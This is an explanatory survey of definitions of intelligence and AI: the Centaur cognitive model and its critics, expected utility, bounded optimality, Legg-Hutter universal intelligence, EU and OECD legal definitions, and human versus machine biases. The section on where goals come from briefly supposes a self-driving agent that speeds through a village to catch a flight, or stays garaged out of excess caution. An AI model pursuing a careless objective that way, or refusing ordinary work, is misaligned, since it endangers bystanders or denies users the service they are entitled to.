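Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, argue that Centaur lacks the most basic limits of human thought. According to Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025), a reprint of a news story from *Science*, their tests found that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, whereas people commonly manage about seven, and that with the right prompt it gave reaction times of one millisecond. Centaur can recall so many digits because the whole list stays in the text that a language model is processing. This damages the case for Centaur as a model of the mind, because nothing in it corresponds to the limited memory that people rely on for the same task.

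Namazova and colleagues found a subtler problem. In most of Centaur's tests, it predicts a person's next choice after seeing all of that person's earlier choices, and a bad model can score well this way. Suppose a game has two slot machines, and the better machine becomes the worse one halfway through. People notice after a few tries and switch. A model that always predicts that the person will repeat their last choice will be right on nearly every turn except the switch, but if it plays the game by itself, it will never switch.

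They therefore made Centaur play by itself, with only its own earlier choices as history. On a game of this kind, it adapted weakly after the change, and in some runs it kept choosing the same machine to the end. Llama without the extra training predicted people's choices less well but switched machines more like people do. On a card-sorting test outside its training data, Centaur made far more errors than people do, both by sticking to a rule after it had changed and by abandoning a rule that still worked.

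Binz and colleagues had also run Centaur by itself, and reported success. In a slot-machine game called the horizon task, it averaged 54.12 points to people's 52.78 and explored unfamiliar options about as much. Namazova and colleagues used the same game but looked at how choices changed with the number of turns left. People explore more when they have more turns in which to use what they learn, and Centaur did not show this pattern. The later test is more informative because average scores can match even when choices change differently over the game.

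In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) asked whether Centaur uses the instructions at all. On four tasks, they deleted the instructions or replaced them with an order to answer "J" every time. Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the older models on all four. On two of the tasks, it did so even when they left only the list of keys the person had pressed. It did best with the original text, so it does use the context to some extent.

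Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions. Their test with "J" is weak evidence for this, because Binz and colleagues trained Centaur to predict what people do, not to follow instructions, and the transcript showed a person who was clearly not pressing "J" every time. The test with only the key presses is more informative, because if a model can beat older models without any description of the task, a good score doesn't show that it has captured how people think about the task. In Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute says that four tasks don't refute the whole programme but do shift the burden of proof.

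### Prediction without explanation

Bowers and colleagues also argue that even a perfect match with human behaviour would not explain the mind. An analogue clock and a digital clock can show the same time with different mechanisms. Orr and colleagues add that Centaur could learn almost any regular pattern, including ones impossible for humans, such as memories that improve with disuse. If its predictions failed, nobody could say which idea about the mind was wrong, because the fault might lie in the data, the training method or any of its 70 billion parameters.

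Centaur's makers accept much of this criticism. Binz agreed in The New York Times (2025) that it doesn't yet provide a new theory of the mind, "at least not out of the box", but hoped it would serve as a benchmark for theories. In *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026), Jagadish, Binz and others accept that such models may rely on shortcuts and produce plausible behaviour for the wrong reasons. They propose using the models to generate hypotheses, which researchers must then check against data from people.

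This is a reasonable defence of Centaur as a tool, but making it means giving up the stronger claim that Centaur thinks as people do. The evidence supports the narrower claim that many of Centaur's choices are human-like on tasks close to its training data. Nobody has shown that it makes those choices by a human-like procedure.

### What imitation offers as science

A psychologist needs a model of the mind to have human limits, such as being able to hold only seven digits, even though that limit would be a defect in a phone. Such limits help psychologists distinguish between theories that otherwise agree.

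Binz and colleagues show how even an opaque model like Centaur can help. In one experiment, people chose between two products, each rated by four experts. The researchers asked another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to explain the choices. It proposed that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. Written as a formula, this rule scored 181.7 on a measure of misfit (lower is better). Centaur scored 72.5, so the choices contained a pattern the rule had missed.

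The researchers then looked at the ten choices where Centaur did best compared with the rule. In all of them, the person had picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. They replaced the strict rule with a blend of take-the-best and simple counting, which scored 71.7. The blend predicts about as well as Centaur, and a reader can understand it.

Binz and colleagues conclude that people combine these two shortcuts instead of weighing up all the ratings. The choices alone can't establish that, because combining the shortcuts is mathematically a way of weighing up all the ratings. If σ is the share of the blend that goes to take-the-best, the formula gives the four experts weights of 1, 1 − 0.5σ, 1 − 0.75σ and 1 − 0.875σ. With σ at 0.4, these are 1, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.65. To find out which steps people take, researchers would have to time them, track their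 eyes or ask them to think aloud.

Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, some of whom helped to build Centaur, went further and let AI agents search for theories with Centaur as the only participant. Over 25 rounds, the agents designed experiments, compared two theories with Centaur's answers and rewrote the weaker one. The researchers then tested the two final theories on ten experiments with real people. Their average squared errors in predicting how often people chose each product were 0.021 and 0.034, compared with 0.110 for take-the-best. Theories from a similar search with human participants had an error of 0.018, but that search had used the same ten experiments, which gave them an advantage.

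A simulated participant can therefore be wrong in many ways and still help researchers find a better theory, as long as it captures the differences between the theories being compared. The products task was close to Centaur's training data, which probably helped. Jagadish and colleagues recommend switching to human participants when experiments move further from that data or when the competing theories start to make similar predictions.

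## Acting rationally: from ideal choice to limited machines

The oldest idea of rational thinking is correct inference. Aristotle set out patterns of argument that always lead from true premises to true conclusions. For example, if every bird hatches from an egg and a penguin is a bird, then a penguin hatches from an egg. Nineteenth-century logicians gave such patterns an exact notation, and by 1965 programs could in principle solve any solvable problem written in it. These programs belong in the "thinking rationally" cell of Russell and Norvig's grid.

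Correct inference is not always necessary for acting well. A person who touches a hot stove pulls back by reflex, and would get a worse burn by first deducing that hot metal damages skin. Correct inference isn't sufficient either, since a program can derive true statements without doing anything useful.

Logic also gives little help under uncertainty. Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), describe a logical rule McCarthy proposed in 1958, that an agent should take any action it believes is guaranteed to achieve one of its goals. Suppose a driver has an hour to reach an airport and can take a motorway or a back road, either of which may have delays. Neither road guarantees catching the flight, so the rule gives the driver no reason to take either. To choose, the driver needs to know how likely each delay is and how much it would matter.

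### Expected utility

A rational agent combines these two things by choosing the action with the highest expected utility. The utility of an outcome is a number that expresses how good it is by the performance measure. The expected utility of an action *a* is the average utility of its possible outcomes *s*, each weighted by its probability if the agent takes that action:

EU(a) = Σ P(s | a) × U(s)

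Suppose the two roads have these travel times:

| Road | Usual time | Time with a delay | Average time | Chance of arriving within an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 30 minutes (80%) | 90 minutes (20%) | 42 minutes | 80% |
| Back road | 45 minutes (95%) | 75 minutes (5%) | 46.5 minutes | 95% |

If catching the flight has a utility of 1 and missing it 0, the motorway has an expected utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, and the back road 0.95, so the driver should take the back road. A delivery driver with no deadline, whose performance measure is average driving time, should take the motorway. Both choices are rational, and they differ only because the performance measures differ.

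A rational choice can still turn out badly. A driver who takes the back road on the one day in twenty when it is slow has made no mistake, because the choice was right given the probabilities the driver had reason to believe. Legg and Hutter (2007) give another example in *Universal Intelligence*. A questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each in turn. "Yes" wins the note and "No" loses it, so by the thirteenth note any sensible player is saying "Yes" every time. Unknown to the player, the questioner will shoot anyone who says "Yes" to the thirteenth. "Yes" is still the intelligent answer, even though someone not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say "No" and survive.

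### Two arguments for the rational agent

Russell and Norvig prefer this definition to the others partly because it is more general than correct inference, which is just one of several ways to act well. It covers the reflex at the stove as well as the driver's calculation, and it allows a machine to use methods that no person would.

This is a good argument against defining AI by logic, but defining it by rational action may be too general. A thermostat whose performance measure is "the heating is on whenever the room is below 19°C" gets a perfect score, and few people would call it intelligent. Wang's complaint about the pocket calculator applies here too. Doing the best thing shows intelligence only if the task is hard or varied enough, so the definition needs to specify which tasks count.

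Their other reason is that the standard is mathematically well defined, so engineers can often work backwards from it to designs that provably meet it. Engineers can't do this with imitation. Anyone can use the figures in the table to check which road is better, but no calculation shows whether a driver's choice is human-like enough.

But someone must supply the utilities and probabilities before the calculation can begin. The 80% for the motorway might come from all of last year's journeys or only from wet Friday evenings, and these could give different answers. Wang makes the same point about formal definitions in general, noting that people still argue about how to apply the axioms of probability, although the axioms themselves are settled. Another problem with the promise of provable designs is that no machine can meet the standard in most real settings.

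### Why perfect rationality is out of reach

Russell and Subramanian describe an agent by a function *f* that takes everything the agent has perceived so far and returns an action. V(f, E) is the score that the function is expected to get in a set of environments E. A perfectly rational agent has the function with the highest score:

f_opt = argmax_f V(f, E)

Here "argmax" means "the *f* that makes the following quantity largest". But *f* ranges over every possible function, including those that no machine can compute in time. A noughts-and-crosses program can examine every continuation before it moves. A chess program that did the same would find the right move, but it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long, and under tournament rules it would lose on time during the opening. Russell and Subramanian call this calculative rationality, meaning that the program eventually returns what would have been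 the best choice when it started.

One response is to think only for as long as thinking is worth the time. The mathematician I. J. Good suggested in 1971 that a rational agent should maximise expected utility after accounting for the time and effort spent deliberating. But working out which calculations are worth doing also takes calculation, and is often harder than solving the original problem.

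### Satisficing

Herbert Simon, who built the General Problem Solver with Newell, wanted a theory of choice that real people could follow. In 1955 he proposed replacing the "global rationality of economic man" with behaviour compatible with the information and computing capacity that organisms actually have, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*.

Herbert Simon's best-known suggestion is satisficing, which means searching until an option reaches a preset "aspiration level" and then stopping. Someone selling a car might take the first offer above £5,000. This is easy to do, and the seller doesn't have to predict every later offer.

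Satisficing is a plausible description of what people do, but it doesn't explain why the aspiration level should be £5,000 and not £6,000. Russell and Subramanian note that researchers have calculated the best level for certain problems, but object that this adjusts one setting of an otherwise fixed design, and so gives no general method for designing limited agents.

### Bounded optimality

Russell and Subramanian's own proposal is to look for the best program instead of the best action. If M is a particular machine and L_M is the set of all programs that it can run, a bounded-optimal agent runs the program

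l_opt = argmax_{l ∈ L_M} V(l, M, E)

V(l, M, E) is the expected score of program *l* when it runs on machine M in the environments E. The score reflects the time the program spends computing, because the environment keeps running while it does so. Some program in the set must score at least as well as all the others, so a machine can always meet this standard.

They illustrate it with a machine that reads the address on each letter and has to send it to the right bin before the next letter arrives. Suppose the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the following ten seconds, and the machine has three procedures for reading addresses. The fast one takes 2 seconds and has a quality of 0.2, the medium one takes 5 seconds and has a quality of 0.5, and the slow one takes 7 seconds and has a quality of 0.7. If time runs out, the machine uses the best answer it has, and scores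 nothing if it has none.

| Program | Calculation | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Fast only | 0.8 × 0.2 | 0.16 |
| Medium only | 0.5 × 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Slow only | 0.3 × 0.7 | 0.21 |
| Fast, then medium | 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 | 0.25 |

The slow procedure gives the best answers but finishes in time for only 30% of letters, so the medium one is better on this machine. On a machine twice as fast, the slow procedure would take 3.5 seconds and score 0.65 × 0.7 = 0.455, compared with 0.375 for the medium one. The rational choice of procedure therefore depends on the hardware. The example also gives a reason, which satisficing lacked, for accepting a quality of 0.5 instead of trying for 0.7.

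Limits can change which strategies are stable between rational opponents. In the Prisoners' Dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. If players with unlimited reasoning know how many rounds they will play, the only stable outcome is that they betray each other in every round. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem by Abraham Neyman showing that mostly cooperative play can be stable if the players are simple enough machines.

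Bounded optimality moves the hard work from the machine to its designer. A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold any one of about 2 to the power of 67 million programs, and Russell and Subramanian don't claim to know which of them plays the best chess. Their proofs are for much simpler machines, like the letter sorter, that run a fixed list of procedures. The designer also has to know which environments the machine may face and how likely each one is.

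Engineers now face the same kind of problem with language models, which often answer better if they spend more computation on a question. *Intelligence Under Time Constraints* (2026) lists bounded optimality among the precursors of work on allocating this computation. Zhai (2026), in *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization*, trained a small program to predict which questions should get more of a fixed computing budget. This raised accuracy on a set of mathematics problems by up to a relative 12.8% over simpler ways of dividing the same budget.

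The models themselves are less good at such decisions, and one that solves problems well can still be bad at deciding which are worth its effort. *R³-Bench* (2026) gave six leading models sets of problems with a shared budget. Five solved more than half of the problems, but only one changed its strategy in a resource-rational way more than half the time.

### Universal intelligence

Bounded optimality doesn't solve the problem of the thermostat, which may well be running the best program for its hardware. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter deal with this by requiring breadth. After comparing psychologists' definitions, they define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In their example, if the rules of chess were changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue, the computer that beat him in 1997, would be useless until people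 reprogrammed it.

To express this mathematically, they describe a series of turns in which the agent acts and the environment returns an observation and a reward. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two 50-cent coins and the agent guesses the number of heads, keeping the coins if it is right. If the coins are fair, always guessing "one" earns an average of 50 cents a round, while always guessing "zero" or always guessing "two" earns an average of 25 cents. If the coins are biased, an intelligent agent will notice after a while and change its guess.

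The agent's universal intelligence is its total score over all such environments, with simpler ones counting for more:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | The agent: a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history |
| μ | An environment: a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward |
| E | Every environment that a computer could describe and in which total reward never exceeds 1 |
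| V(π, μ) | The total reward the agent can expect in environment μ |
| K(μ) | The complexity of μ: the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it |
| 2^(−K(μ)) | The weight of μ, which halves with each extra bit |

Suppose there were only two environments, with complexities of 3 and 5 bits. Their weights would be 1/8 and 1/32. An agent that earns 0.6 in the simpler one and 0.2 in the other scores 0.075 + 0.00625, or about 0.081. An agent that earns 0.2 in the simpler one and 1.0 in the other has a higher unweighted average but scores only about 0.056.

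Legg and Hutter justify these weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. People asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next, but an intelligence test would mark 58 wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to performance in many environments but rejects this appeal to simplicity. The objection is reasonable, because the example shows that testers reward simple answers but doesn't show that such answers usually work in the world.

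The measure also has two technical problems. First, no program can compute K in general, so the score can only be approximated, and Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, accept that building a practical test from it is not straightforward. Second, K depends on the programming language. Legg and Hutter point out that changing the language changes K by at most a constant, and that this constant is small for reasonable languages. But the weights are powers of two, so a difference of 20 bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

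In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that an unlucky choice of language makes AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible score, misbehave drastically. They concluded that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective", even though Hutter had helped to create the measure. This weakens Russell and Norvig's second argument, because each version of the measure is exact but mathematics doesn't determine which version to use. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still uses the measure, though only as inspiration for a rough scale on which AGI and superintelligence need no precise thresholds.

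### Wang's rival definition

AIXI also needs unlimited computing power. Legg and Hutter did not see this as a fault in their definition, because they thought people don't normally judge intelligence relative to the resources it uses. Wang replies that every intelligence test has a time limit, stated or not, and that people don't usually consider it intelligent to check every possibility and pick the best.

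Wang defines intelligence as a system's ability to "adapt to its environment while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". Knowledge is insufficient if the system lacks a procedure that solves the problem perfectly, and resources are insufficient if it lacks the time or memory to run one. Such a system has to be finite, with limited speed and memory. It must work in real time, since new tasks can arrive at any moment and a late answer may be worthless. It must also be open, so it can't reject a task because the content is unfamiliar.

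The last two conditions make the definition stricter than Simon's bounded rationality, which a system could satisfy by accepting only tasks within its abilities. They also distinguish Wang's view from Russell's. Russell's bounded-optimal agent runs a program that its designer selected from a given set, whereas Wang wants a system that assembles a new procedure for each problem from smaller steps, under unpredictable time pressure.

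Under this definition, the opposite of intelligence is a fixed ability, however great. The noughts-and-crosses program that never loses has no intelligence, because it has all the knowledge and time it needs. Wang accepts that such programs are often the better choice in a stable environment.

For Wang, a system adapts if it adjusts its behaviour sensibly in light of its past experience, even if the future differs from that experience and the adjustment makes things worse. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to Wang, suggests that success at tasks should play a slightly larger part in the definition of intelligence, since this is closer to how people use the word for animals and human experts.

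The reply seems right. Wang's point is convincing for a single unlucky outcome, like the thirteenth $10 note, but a system that adjusts constantly and fails at nearly everything would be a strange example of intelligence. The rational-agent definition already judges a system by its *expected* success, which excuses bad luck but not failure at nearly everything.

Stone (2020), in *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI*, also objects that the definition fails Wang's own test of exactness, because nobody can understand "insufficient knowledge and resources" without reading the two and a half pages that explain it. Rapaport questions Wang's contrast between intelligence and ordinary computation, because AI researchers have used procedures that find a good enough answer instead of a perfect one from the beginning. However, *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) supports Wang's emphasis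 on limited resources. It defines intelligence as a "resource-bounded capacity" and keeps Legg and Hutter's requirement that it work across a range of environments.

### Where the goals come from

The main objection to the rational-agent definition is that it leaves out where the goals come from. Russell and Subramanian treat the utility function as external to the agent, part of the problem the designer has to solve. In Legg and Hutter's framework, the rewards come from the environment. Either way, an agent that does something terrible counts as perfectly rational if it scores highly on the performance measure.

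It is easy to write a careless performance measure. If a self-driving car's only goal is to catch the flight, the best plan may include driving through a village at twice the speed limit. Russell and Norvig describe the opposite mistake, where a strict goal of safety keeps the car in the garage because any journey carries some risk. A more capable agent makes the problem of careless measures worse because it is better at finding plans that its designer forgot to rule out.

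A defender can answer that the definition is useful because it separates how well an agent pursues its goals from whether those goals are good. The same theory then applies to a system that dispatches ambulances and to one that commits fraud. Modelling machines on people wouldn't guarantee good goals either, since people commit fraud too. This is a fair defence of the definition as an account of rationality, but engineers need to aim for more than rationality. Russell and Norvig themselves write that the usual model, in which people give the machine a fully specified objective, is probably wrong in the long run. Some researchers propose machines that learn their goals from people instead.

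### Who uses which definition

Most AI research has aimed at correct or optimal results. In *That's AI?*, Sweeney (2003) classified 996 works of AI research and placed 987 of them (99%) on the rational side of the grid. Only 27 were on the human side. Of these, 22 modelled human thinking and five, including ELIZA, modelled only human behaviour. The two groups overlap because some programs both imitate people and look for the right answer.

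The field was less one-sided than these figures suggest. All 996 works came from the bibliography of a 1995 textbook by Russell and Norvig, who favour the rational approach. Sweeney's category is also broad, since it includes any system meant to give the right answer, even if its makers didn't think of it as a rational agent.

Krafft and colleagues surveyed researchers directly and found a smaller majority. In their second survey it was about two thirds, both when researchers chose the best example and when they chose the category that matters most for describing AI. By contrast, slightly more than half of the definitions in policy documents compared AI with people.

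All of these samples are small, but a cruder check that didn't depend on anyone's judgement gave a similar result. The word "human" appeared in 28% of researchers' definitions and 62% of those in policy documents. In a typical example, quoted in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), a 2019 Finnish government report defined AI as devices, software and systems that learn and make decisions "in almost the same manner as people".

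### The legal definitions

The most influential official definitions have since moved towards the rational side. Krafft and colleagues recommended one that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, had adopted in 2019. Like the US statute, it referred to "human-defined objectives". The OECD's current, revised definition describes a machine-based system that, for explicit or implicit objectives, infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. Under this definition, systems differ in autonomy and in how much they adapt after deployment.

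The European Union's AI Act uses almost the same words in Article 3(1), but requires a system to have some autonomy. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain that a system need not adapt after deployment to qualify. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but left this definition unchanged, as shown in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

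Both definitions fit best in the "acting rationally" cell, because they describe a system by its objectives and its effects on an environment, without comparing it to people. But neither requires the system to act ideally. A spam filter that misses half of all spam is a poor rational agent but is still legally an AI system. This makes sense for regulators, who have to deal with bad systems as well as good ones.

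The Act also differs from the rational-agent definition because its coverage depends on how a system works. A rational agent may consist entirely of hand-written rules, as long as they produce the best actions. The Act doesn't cover systems that only carry out rules defined by people, and the Commission's non-binding guidelines also exclude some simple statistical methods.

According to the Commission, a system's implicit objectives may arise from its training data or its interactions, and people may have to deduce them from its behaviour. The Commission distinguishes a system's objectives from its "intended purpose", the use the provider has in mind. An office assistant's objective might be to answer questions about a set of documents accurately, while its intended purpose is to help a particular department do its work. A system can therefore meet its objective and still fail at its intended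 purpose.

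## Where the two aims come apart, and where language models fall

A human-like machine and a rational one often do the same thing, because people often do what is best. We can tell the two apart only on tasks where people predictably do something else.

### Playing to win and playing like a person

Chess offers many such tasks, since strong programs can evaluate every move and websites have recorded hundreds of millions of human games. Stockfish, one of the strongest programs, searches for the move that gives it the best chance of winning. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) introduced Maia, a program built to predict the move, good or bad, that a person of a given strength will play.

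They trained nine versions of Maia, each on 12 million online games between players in one band of skill. The bands ran from a rating of 1100, well below the website's average of 1525, to 1900, well above it. They then compared Maia with Stockfish and with Leela, a program that learnt by playing against itself, on about 500,000 positions from each band. The table gives each program's accuracy in the band where it did best.

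| Program | Aim | Human moves predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, searching 5 half-moves ahead | Win | 35.4% |
| Stockfish, searching 15 half-moves ahead | Win | 41.1% |
| Leela, strongest version | Win | 46.0% |
| Maia, trained on players rated 1100 | Predict people | 50.8% |
| Maia, trained on players rated 1900 | Predict people | 52.9% |

Maia was also better than Leela at predicting blunders, the serious mistakes that a program playing to win tries to avoid.

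An accuracy of 52.9% is better than it sounds, because players of equal strength often choose different moves in the same position, and Maia predicts only one. But always playing the most likely move also makes Maia less human-like over a whole game than you might expect from its accuracy. Suppose 40% of players find the best move in a position, and the other 60% are spread evenly over six blunders. The best move is still the most likely one, so Maia plays it every time, although most players would blunder.

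*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) has since reported that Maia-3 predicts 57.1% of human moves, compared with 52.0% for Maia-2 on the same test. *Matilda* (2026) reports that stronger players are easier to predict, with Maia-3 predicting 52.1% of moves by players rated 900 to 1200 and 61.2% by those rated 2500 to 2800. Monroe and colleagues also used the same network design in the chess engine Leela, which gained over 100 rating points and won tournaments against Stockfish. The same design can therefore serve either aim, depending on whether it is trained to match people or to win.

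A model can match people's moves without matching their thinking. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, studied Maia-2, a single chess network that takes the player's rating as an input. They collected over a million positions in which it blunders at its lowest rating setting but finds the best move at higher ones. Simple classifiers could read 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, from the network's internal activity with about 96% accuracy, and almost the same accuracy at every rating setting. When the researchers retrained only the final layer, which turns internal activity into a move, the rate at which the network found the best move at ratings below 1200 rose from 14.4% to 82.8% on new positions.

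So at its novice setting the network has the information but doesn't use it. Subasioglu and Subasioglu define mimicry as reproducing the outward signs of a capacity without the mechanism it normally requires, and Maia-2 seems to reproduce the outward signs of an incapacity in the same way. Human novices also overlook threats that they would recognise if someone pointed them out, so the result doesn't prove that they think differently from the network. Still, beginners probably don't register all 172 concepts as reliably as experts do.

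### Linda and the ultimatum game

The best-known test of reasoning on which people go wrong comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. It describes Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. People then have to choose the more probable of two statements about her:

- (a) She works as a bank teller.
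- (b) She works as a bank teller and is also an active feminist.

Charness, Karni and Levin (2010) report that 85% of people in the 1983 experiment thought (b), that the woman is a feminist bank teller, was more likely than (a), that she is a bank teller. This breaks the conjunction rule, P(A and B) ≤ P(A). If five of every 100 women who fit the description are bank tellers, at most five can be feminist bank tellers. A rational machine therefore answers (a), while a human-like machine usually answers (b).

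The effect is still easy to find. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset on over 2,000 people, includes a version in which each person rated one of the two statements from 1 (extremely improbable) to 6 (extremely probable). The average rating was 2.43 for "bank teller" and 3.38 for the feminist bank teller.

Some psychologists blame the mistake on the wording. People may take (a) to mean that Linda is a bank teller and *not* a feminist, in which case (b) could well be more probable. People also make the mistake much less often when the question asks how many of 100 such women fit each description. A machine that copies human answers has to copy this sensitivity to wording.

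In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. A machine that maximises its own money should accept any offer above zero. In laboratory experiments, however, people reject offers below 20% of the total about half the time, and proposers typically offer 40% to 50%. A human-like machine would make and reject offers as people do.

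However, rejecting money is irrational only if money is all the player cares about. Suppose a player's utility is the money received, minus half of any amount by which the other player gets more. An offer of $2 is then worth 2 − 0.5 × (8 − 2) = −1, which is worse than the zero from rejecting it, while an offer of $3 is worth 3 − 0.5 × (7 − 3) = 1. A rational agent with this utility function rejects $2 and accepts $3. This defence does not work for the Linda problem, because no preferences can make a conjunction more probable than one of its parts.

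Even a machine designed only to maximize its own earnings should make generous offers when splitting $10 with people. If people would accept 30% of $1 offers and 95% of $4 offers, offering $1 earns the machine an average of 0.3 × $9 = $2.70, while offering $4 earns 0.95 × $6 = $5.70. The $4 offer would look fair-minded, although the machine's performance measure doesn't include fairness.

### Are human mistakes rational after all?

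Some mistakes may result from thinking efficiently. The psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths argue that human thinking is often close to the best use of limited time and memory. This view, called resource rationality, applies bounded optimality to the human mind.

One example is anchoring, the tendency for an irrelevant number to pull people's estimates towards it. Suppose someone starts from a number 16 units away from the right answer. Each adjustment halves the remaining distance, but the effort it takes is as bad as 3 units of error. The first adjustment removes 8 units and the second removes 4, so both are worth making. The third would remove only 2, so the best policy is to stop 4 units short, which looks like a bias towards the starting number.

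If most human mistakes are like this, the two aims are closer than they look. A rational machine with human limits would make human mistakes, and other rational machines would differ from people mainly because they have different limits.

The strongest evidence against a simple version of this view comes from chess. Cutting Stockfish's search from 15 half-moves to five made it worse at predicting people's moves. It should have improved if people blundered only because they can't search far enough ahead. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that every version of Stockfish predicted strong players better than weak ones. Adding search to Maia lowered its accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points.

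A defender can answer that these are the wrong limits, because people are short of memory and attention, and they recognise patterns instead of examining thousands of positions. That is a fair reply, but it makes the theory hard to test, since almost any mistake is optimal under some set of limits. To test it, researchers would have to measure people's limits first and then use them to predict the mistakes.

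Other mistakes would take very little effort to avoid. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, quote a pair of questions that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. People who have just received $1,000 choose between another $500 for certain and a 50% chance of another $1,000. Most take the certain $500. People who have just received $2,000 choose between losing $500 for certain and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. Most take the gamble. Yet in both cases the choice is between ending up with $1,500 for certain and having an equal chance of $1,000 or $2,000, which people could work out with a single sum. Ignoring money one already has may be a useful shortcut in daily life without being the best one available to a human mind. Resource rationality probably explains part of the gap between human and rational choices, but nobody has shown that it explains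 all of it.

### How training mixes the two aims

Developers of language models pursue both aims, usually one after the other. They first train a model to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of mostly human writing. Maia was trained with the same aim, on chess moves instead of words. To predict well, the model has to imitate whoever seems to be writing, so training rewards it for reproducing a careless writer's mistakes.

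Next, developers often train the model on human ratings. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to give each answer a score *r* that predicts their choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

An answer that scores one point more than another should win 73% of comparisons. Developers then adjust the language model to produce high-scoring answers. The score is a performance measure, as in the definition of a rational agent, but it measures what people like to read, which may be neither what a person would write nor what is true. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, the scoring formula also assumes that the ratings are consistent with one another, which is a strong assumption about people.

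Developers may also reward success at tasks that a program can check, such as solving a mathematics problem or writing code that passes its tests. This reward does not depend on how closely the model resembles people.

*Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier findings that a language model's biases come mainly from learning to predict text, and that later training to follow instructions amplifies them.

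Bini and colleagues tested twelve models from 2023 and 2024 on six questions about preferences, such as choices between gambles, and ten about beliefs, such as judgements of probability. More advanced models gave more human-like answers to the preference questions and more rational answers to the belief questions. Claude 2 gave the typical human answer to one preference question, and the newer Claude 3 Opus gave it to four. Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two belief questions correctly, and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten.

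Bini and colleagues suspect that training on ratings caused the first trend and that more data and computing power caused the second. Their experiment can't confirm this because the newer models differed from the older ones in many ways.

A model can also copy a preference that people's choices do not show. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 that two currencies, Tenits and Tanas, had equal value, and that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, 28 Tenits to 26 Tanas, and so on. Anyone would take the larger sum, so these choices reveal no liking for Tenits. The models nevertheless favoured Tenits.

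In another experiment, the models read scientific summaries about loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. The more loss aversion a summary reported in people, the more the models showed, even though the text described it as a bias. This is weaker evidence of blind copying, because the prompt included an instruction to answer using only the information provided.

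### Do language models share human biases?

Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested seven models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on 30 management decisions. Each decision came in two versions that differed only in something that should make no difference, such as an irrelevant number. Kraishan collected 12,350 answers and scored each bias as

s = ±(average answer with the added feature − average answer without it) / (n − 1)

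where *n* is the number of answer options. The sign is chosen so that a positive score means a shift in the direction typical of people. On an 11-point scale, a score of 0.163 is a shift of about 1.6 points.

| Bias | What people tend to do | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Move towards an irrelevant number | +0.163 |
| Availability | Judge by how easily examples come to mind | −0.035 |
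| Escalation | Continue because of past investment | −0.070 |
| Confirmation | Favour evidence for what they already believe | −0.139 |
| Framing | Change their answer with the wording | −0.336 |
| Loss aversion | Weigh losses more than equal gains | −0.586 |

Only anchoring was human-like. Framing reliably shifted the models' answers in the opposite direction to people's, which is neither human-like nor rational, since a rational agent's answer wouldn't depend on the wording. The other negative scores, even the large one for loss aversion, were not statistically reliable with only five decisions per bias.

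If these biases came from saving effort, as resource rationality suggests for people, more reasoning should shrink them. Kraishan found no reliable reduction in any model as it produced more reasoning text. But the models averaged no more than about 3,400 tokens (pieces of words) per answer, so much longer reasoning might still help.

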